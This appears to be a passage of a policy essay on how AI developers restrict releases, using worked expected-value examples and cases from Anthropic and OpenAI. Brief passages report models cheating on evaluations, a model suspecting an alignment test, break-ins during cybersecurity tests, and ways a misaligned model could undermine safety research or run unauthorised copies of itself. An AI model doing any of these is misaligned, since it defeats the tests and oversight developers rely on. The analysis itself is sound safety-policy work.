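A restriction should match the gap it is meant to cover, as with the compensating measures in British nuclear plants. Having fewer users reduces harms that add up from many small failures, such as bad medical advice. Limits on permissions work better against harm that a single agent could cause, which having fewer users does much less to reduce. An agent that can read a company's files but can't change them or send anything out can do only limited damage, provided that software the agent can't alter enforces those limits.

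Safeguards such as filters can preserve more of the benefit. Suppose a filter prevents 90% of the harm from a full release but loses 2 units of value to blocked legitimate requests and extra computing. At a 9.1% chance of a flaw, the full release is then worth 39, far more than the small one. If the filter prevents only half the harm, the full release is worth 2.5 and the small release is again better. Filters mainly protect against misuse by people, and do little about what the model itself might do with its permissions.

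A staged release starts small and expands if nothing goes wrong. If the first stage would expose 60% of serious flaws, completing it without trouble lowers the probability of such a flaw from 9.1% to 3.8%, and full release becomes slightly better than staying small. If it would expose only half of them, the probability falls to 4.8% and the developer should wait. The flaw must also be able to appear at that stage, so a trial without internet access provides little evidence about what an agent would do online.

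Developers can also widen the capability margin, which means treating a model as dangerous at a lower test score. One reason to do this is that a model may score higher with a larger token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60, and a model scores 40 with the smaller budget. A 59% improvement would take it to about 64, so the developer should apply the stronger safeguards to this model.

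Scores can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and it fell to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. For a safety decision, though, underestimates are the dangerous errors. A margin also can't cover deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But 52% of those samples showed clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test, while none of the comparison runs did.

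If permission to use a model lapses at a short review date, such as after 90 days, the developer must produce new evidence to renew it, whereas open-ended permission continues until somebody else finds a reason to stop. A review date has little effect unless the developer can withdraw the model, which gets harder as customers come to depend on it. A hospital that has built its appointment system around a model can't stop using it overnight, so the developer should make sure customers have a fallback before they start using the model.

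| Restriction | Does it need logs? | What remains if the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | Only a record of who has access | Nothing |
| Fewer permissions | Not to enforce the limits, but to find attempts to get round them | Whatever limits each user chooses |
| Staged release | Yes, because each stage depends on what happened in the last | Stages before publication |
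| Early safeguards | Not to block requests, but to find what the filters miss | Little, since users can drop the filters and train the model not to refuse |
| Wider capability margin | No | All of it, because the developer applies it before publication |
| Short review date | Yes, as the main source of new evidence | A review that can't undo the release |
| Readiness to withdraw | Yes, to know when to act | Nothing |

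A developer without good logs learns little from each stage of a staged release, so staging only delays the full release. Such a developer should rely mainly on limited permissions and wide margins.

Publishing the weights removes most of these options because nobody can recall the copies. It also has benefits, such as giving every outside researcher white-box access. But the developer in the example could not switch to the small release later, so the evidence has to justify a full release from the start. A cautious developer could first offer the model through an API for several months, log how it is used, and publish the weights only if the results support it.

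### Acting before the evidence is clear

Companies have already used several of these measures without proof that they were necessary. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections called ASL-3, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for dangerous abilities, required these protections unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below a certain threshold. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons capable of mass casualties.

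The protections covered misuse and theft. Filters blocked a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways round them. More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's servers, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as a frontier model and would probably be noticed.

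Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company started work on these measures although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. A developer that starts building safeguards only after a model is proven dangerous will not have them ready at that point. Anthropic still needed evidence to rule out that Opus 4 required the next level of protection, and it kept the option of removing ASL-3 if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

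OpenAI made a similar choice three months later. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do so and called the decision precautionary.

Better tests might have settled both questions, but the common ones could not. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed how eight AI companies tested for biological risk and found that they most often used public sets of questions. Models had quickly reached top scores on these, and it was unclear what the scores implied about real danger. When a test can no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one, treating the model as dangerous is a reasonable default, provided the safeguards impose little burden.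 The safeguards also have to be switched on. The filters that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 did not run on its contractor platforms for the first eleven months.

In August 2026, OpenAI faced the same problem at a higher threshold when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software by itself, or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets without human help. OpenAI paused some internal development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days later, describes the evidence as preliminary and sets out work on monitoring, alignment and security.

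OpenAI then split the release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that most users would get the model but only a limited group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The general release came about a month after the pause, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The split is close to what the worked example favours, a large release of the safer part and a small release of the rest. It works only if ordinary users can't unlock the restricted abilities, so the case for Astra's release depends more on evidence about OpenAI's safeguards than on its tests of what the model can do.

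### When ratings change but arguments don't

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic still kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low".

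Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" after the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Webull reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because of the uncertainty. That was sensible, since Anthropic was slow to notice the break-ins and may have missed other problems too. thezvi, who rejects several of the report's arguments, agrees that "low" is the right rating because the whole analysis could be wrong.

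However, a more cautious word protects people only if it leads to a restriction, and companies write the rules that decide when it does. thezvi notes that Anthropic had also reworded the definitions of its thresholds since the previous report, and expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even then, because a commitment is useful only if it holds when the company would rather ignore it. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants companies to need a much stronger justification for changing them just before a release.

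On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard and was not a response to any incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and it is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

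The pause shows that a company can slow down without proof of danger. But Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress, and outsiders have no agreed test for whether the pause ended too early. The pause also doesn't show how much caution costs. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how a long pause would affect its business.

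### Should a release wait for strong evidence?

A strict default would block any release until the developer had strong evidence that the model was safe. This would prevent some disasters, but it would also give up the benefits of any safe models it blocked. In the worked example, refusing even the small release after the weak test gives up 8.2 units of expected value.

Strict refusal may also help developers who are less careful. Suppose a developer holds back a model with a 9.1% chance of a flaw, and its customers turn to a rival whose model has a 20% chance of one. With the same benefits and harms, fully releasing the rival's model has an expected value of −150, compared with −41 for the careful developer's model. Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, although he adds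 that building it too fast is reckless.

The argument depends on whether customers would switch to the rival and whether the rival is worse, and a developer is badly placed to judge either. Every company can believe that its competitors are less careful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The comparison with a rival also leaves out the small release, which would have served some of the same customers at far lower risk.

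A permissive default has a different fault: it rewards developers for not testing for flaws. Suppose a developer counts the benefit of a release, 50 units for a full one, but not the harm to other people. Its model has a 10% chance of a flaw, and a free test would catch nine flawed models in ten. The developer may release the model fully if it passes, but not at all if it fails. The model has a 91% chance of passing, so testing is worth 45.5 units to the developer. Whether the developer runs the test depends on what it may do without testing.

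| What the rules allow without the test | Value to the developer without the test | Value with the test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 50 | 45.5 | −4.5 |
| Small release | 10 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| No release | 0 | 45.5 | 45.5 |

Under the permissive rule, the developer loses by testing even though the test is free. Allowing only a small release keeps most of the incentive to test that a ban would create. It is also better than a ban when no adequate test exists, because people get some benefit from the model while researchers work on a test. A small release therefore seems the best of the three defaults when nobody can yet produce the evidence.

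Limits on deployment should be stricter when the developer could have supplied the evidence. If the developer refuses to show its incident records on reasonable terms, it shouldn't be able to widen a release until it does. If it never kept the records, it can start now and apply for a wider release once they cover a few months.

If safeguards apply only when a model reaches a certain test score, developers have an incentive to avoid them by testing badly, for example with a small budget or poor tools. Anthropic's 2025 rule reduced this problem by requiring safeguards until the company had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold, which it couldn't do with a half-hearted test. The rule still left Anthropic to judge its own evidence, so it would work better if an independent evaluator decided whether the margin was wide enough.

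Legislation could apply such a rule to every company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Ortutay reports that government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. The law would block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. This would address the worry about less careful rivals, at least within one country, but it would not help if the same weak tests were used to determine what level of safety counts as "matching".

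### Promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause development unilaterally. Its revised policy has a table of thresholds that lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the industry recommendations, because no single developer can make the whole industry safe.

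One practical argument for deploying on weaker evidence is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and loses influence without making anyone much safer. A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a pause would be useful only if leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions and there were some way to verify that they had. But each company can then wait for the others, and AI auditors mostly lack the evidence to verify a pause, so a promise to stop if others do may never bind anyone.

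Anthropic still paused alone nine months after revising its policy, but the revision made such a pause harder to predict. Under a firm commitment, customers, rivals and governments know in advance which finding would make a company stop, and they can object if it doesn't. They learn the standard for a voluntary pause only when the company announces its decision.

A developer could commit to early safeguards and a small first release whenever important evidence is missing, whatever other companies do, and make only the longer pauses depend on its competitors. Even a developer worried about falling behind has little reason to refuse the early commitments, because they are far less of a burden than a full stop.

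### Use inside the company

Most release rules do not cover models that are never released to the public. A company can use a model to work on its own code as soon as training produces a usable version, before any outsider has tested it. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 externally, but its staff use it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on one test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. The agents behind most of the Hugging Face attack also ran on an internal research model.

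Internal use can carry a large risk despite having few users, because those users may give the model very broad permissions. Anthropic's report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include undermining safety research, corrupting the training data of later models and running copies of itself without authorisation, and none of these requires a public release. If internal use is worth 10 units but a flaw would do 200 units of harm instead of 20, the expected value of internal use at a 9.1% chance of a flaw is about −8. A flaw that spreads to the next model could do much more harm, because that model may get a full release.

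Competitors can't easily see internal use either, which makes a joint pause harder to verify. One analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic could pull ahead if it kept advancing internally while other companies slowed down. OpenAI's pause on Astra covered some internal development. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's use inside the company, but the card came out at about the same time as the model, after internal use had begun.

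Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, according to Nolan. That is shorter than even the three weeks METR had for GPT-5. It could still be useful if the evaluators already work inside the company and know its systems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

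A waiting period gives evaluators time, but the company must still decide what the model may do afterwards. thezvi considers internal pilot use valuable evidence if it is properly monitored. A pilot could begin with tasks whose results people check, and the model could be denied permission to change training code, weights or the monitoring system. The company owns the servers, so it can log every action from the first day. If it hasn't done so, it should not widen the model's permissions.
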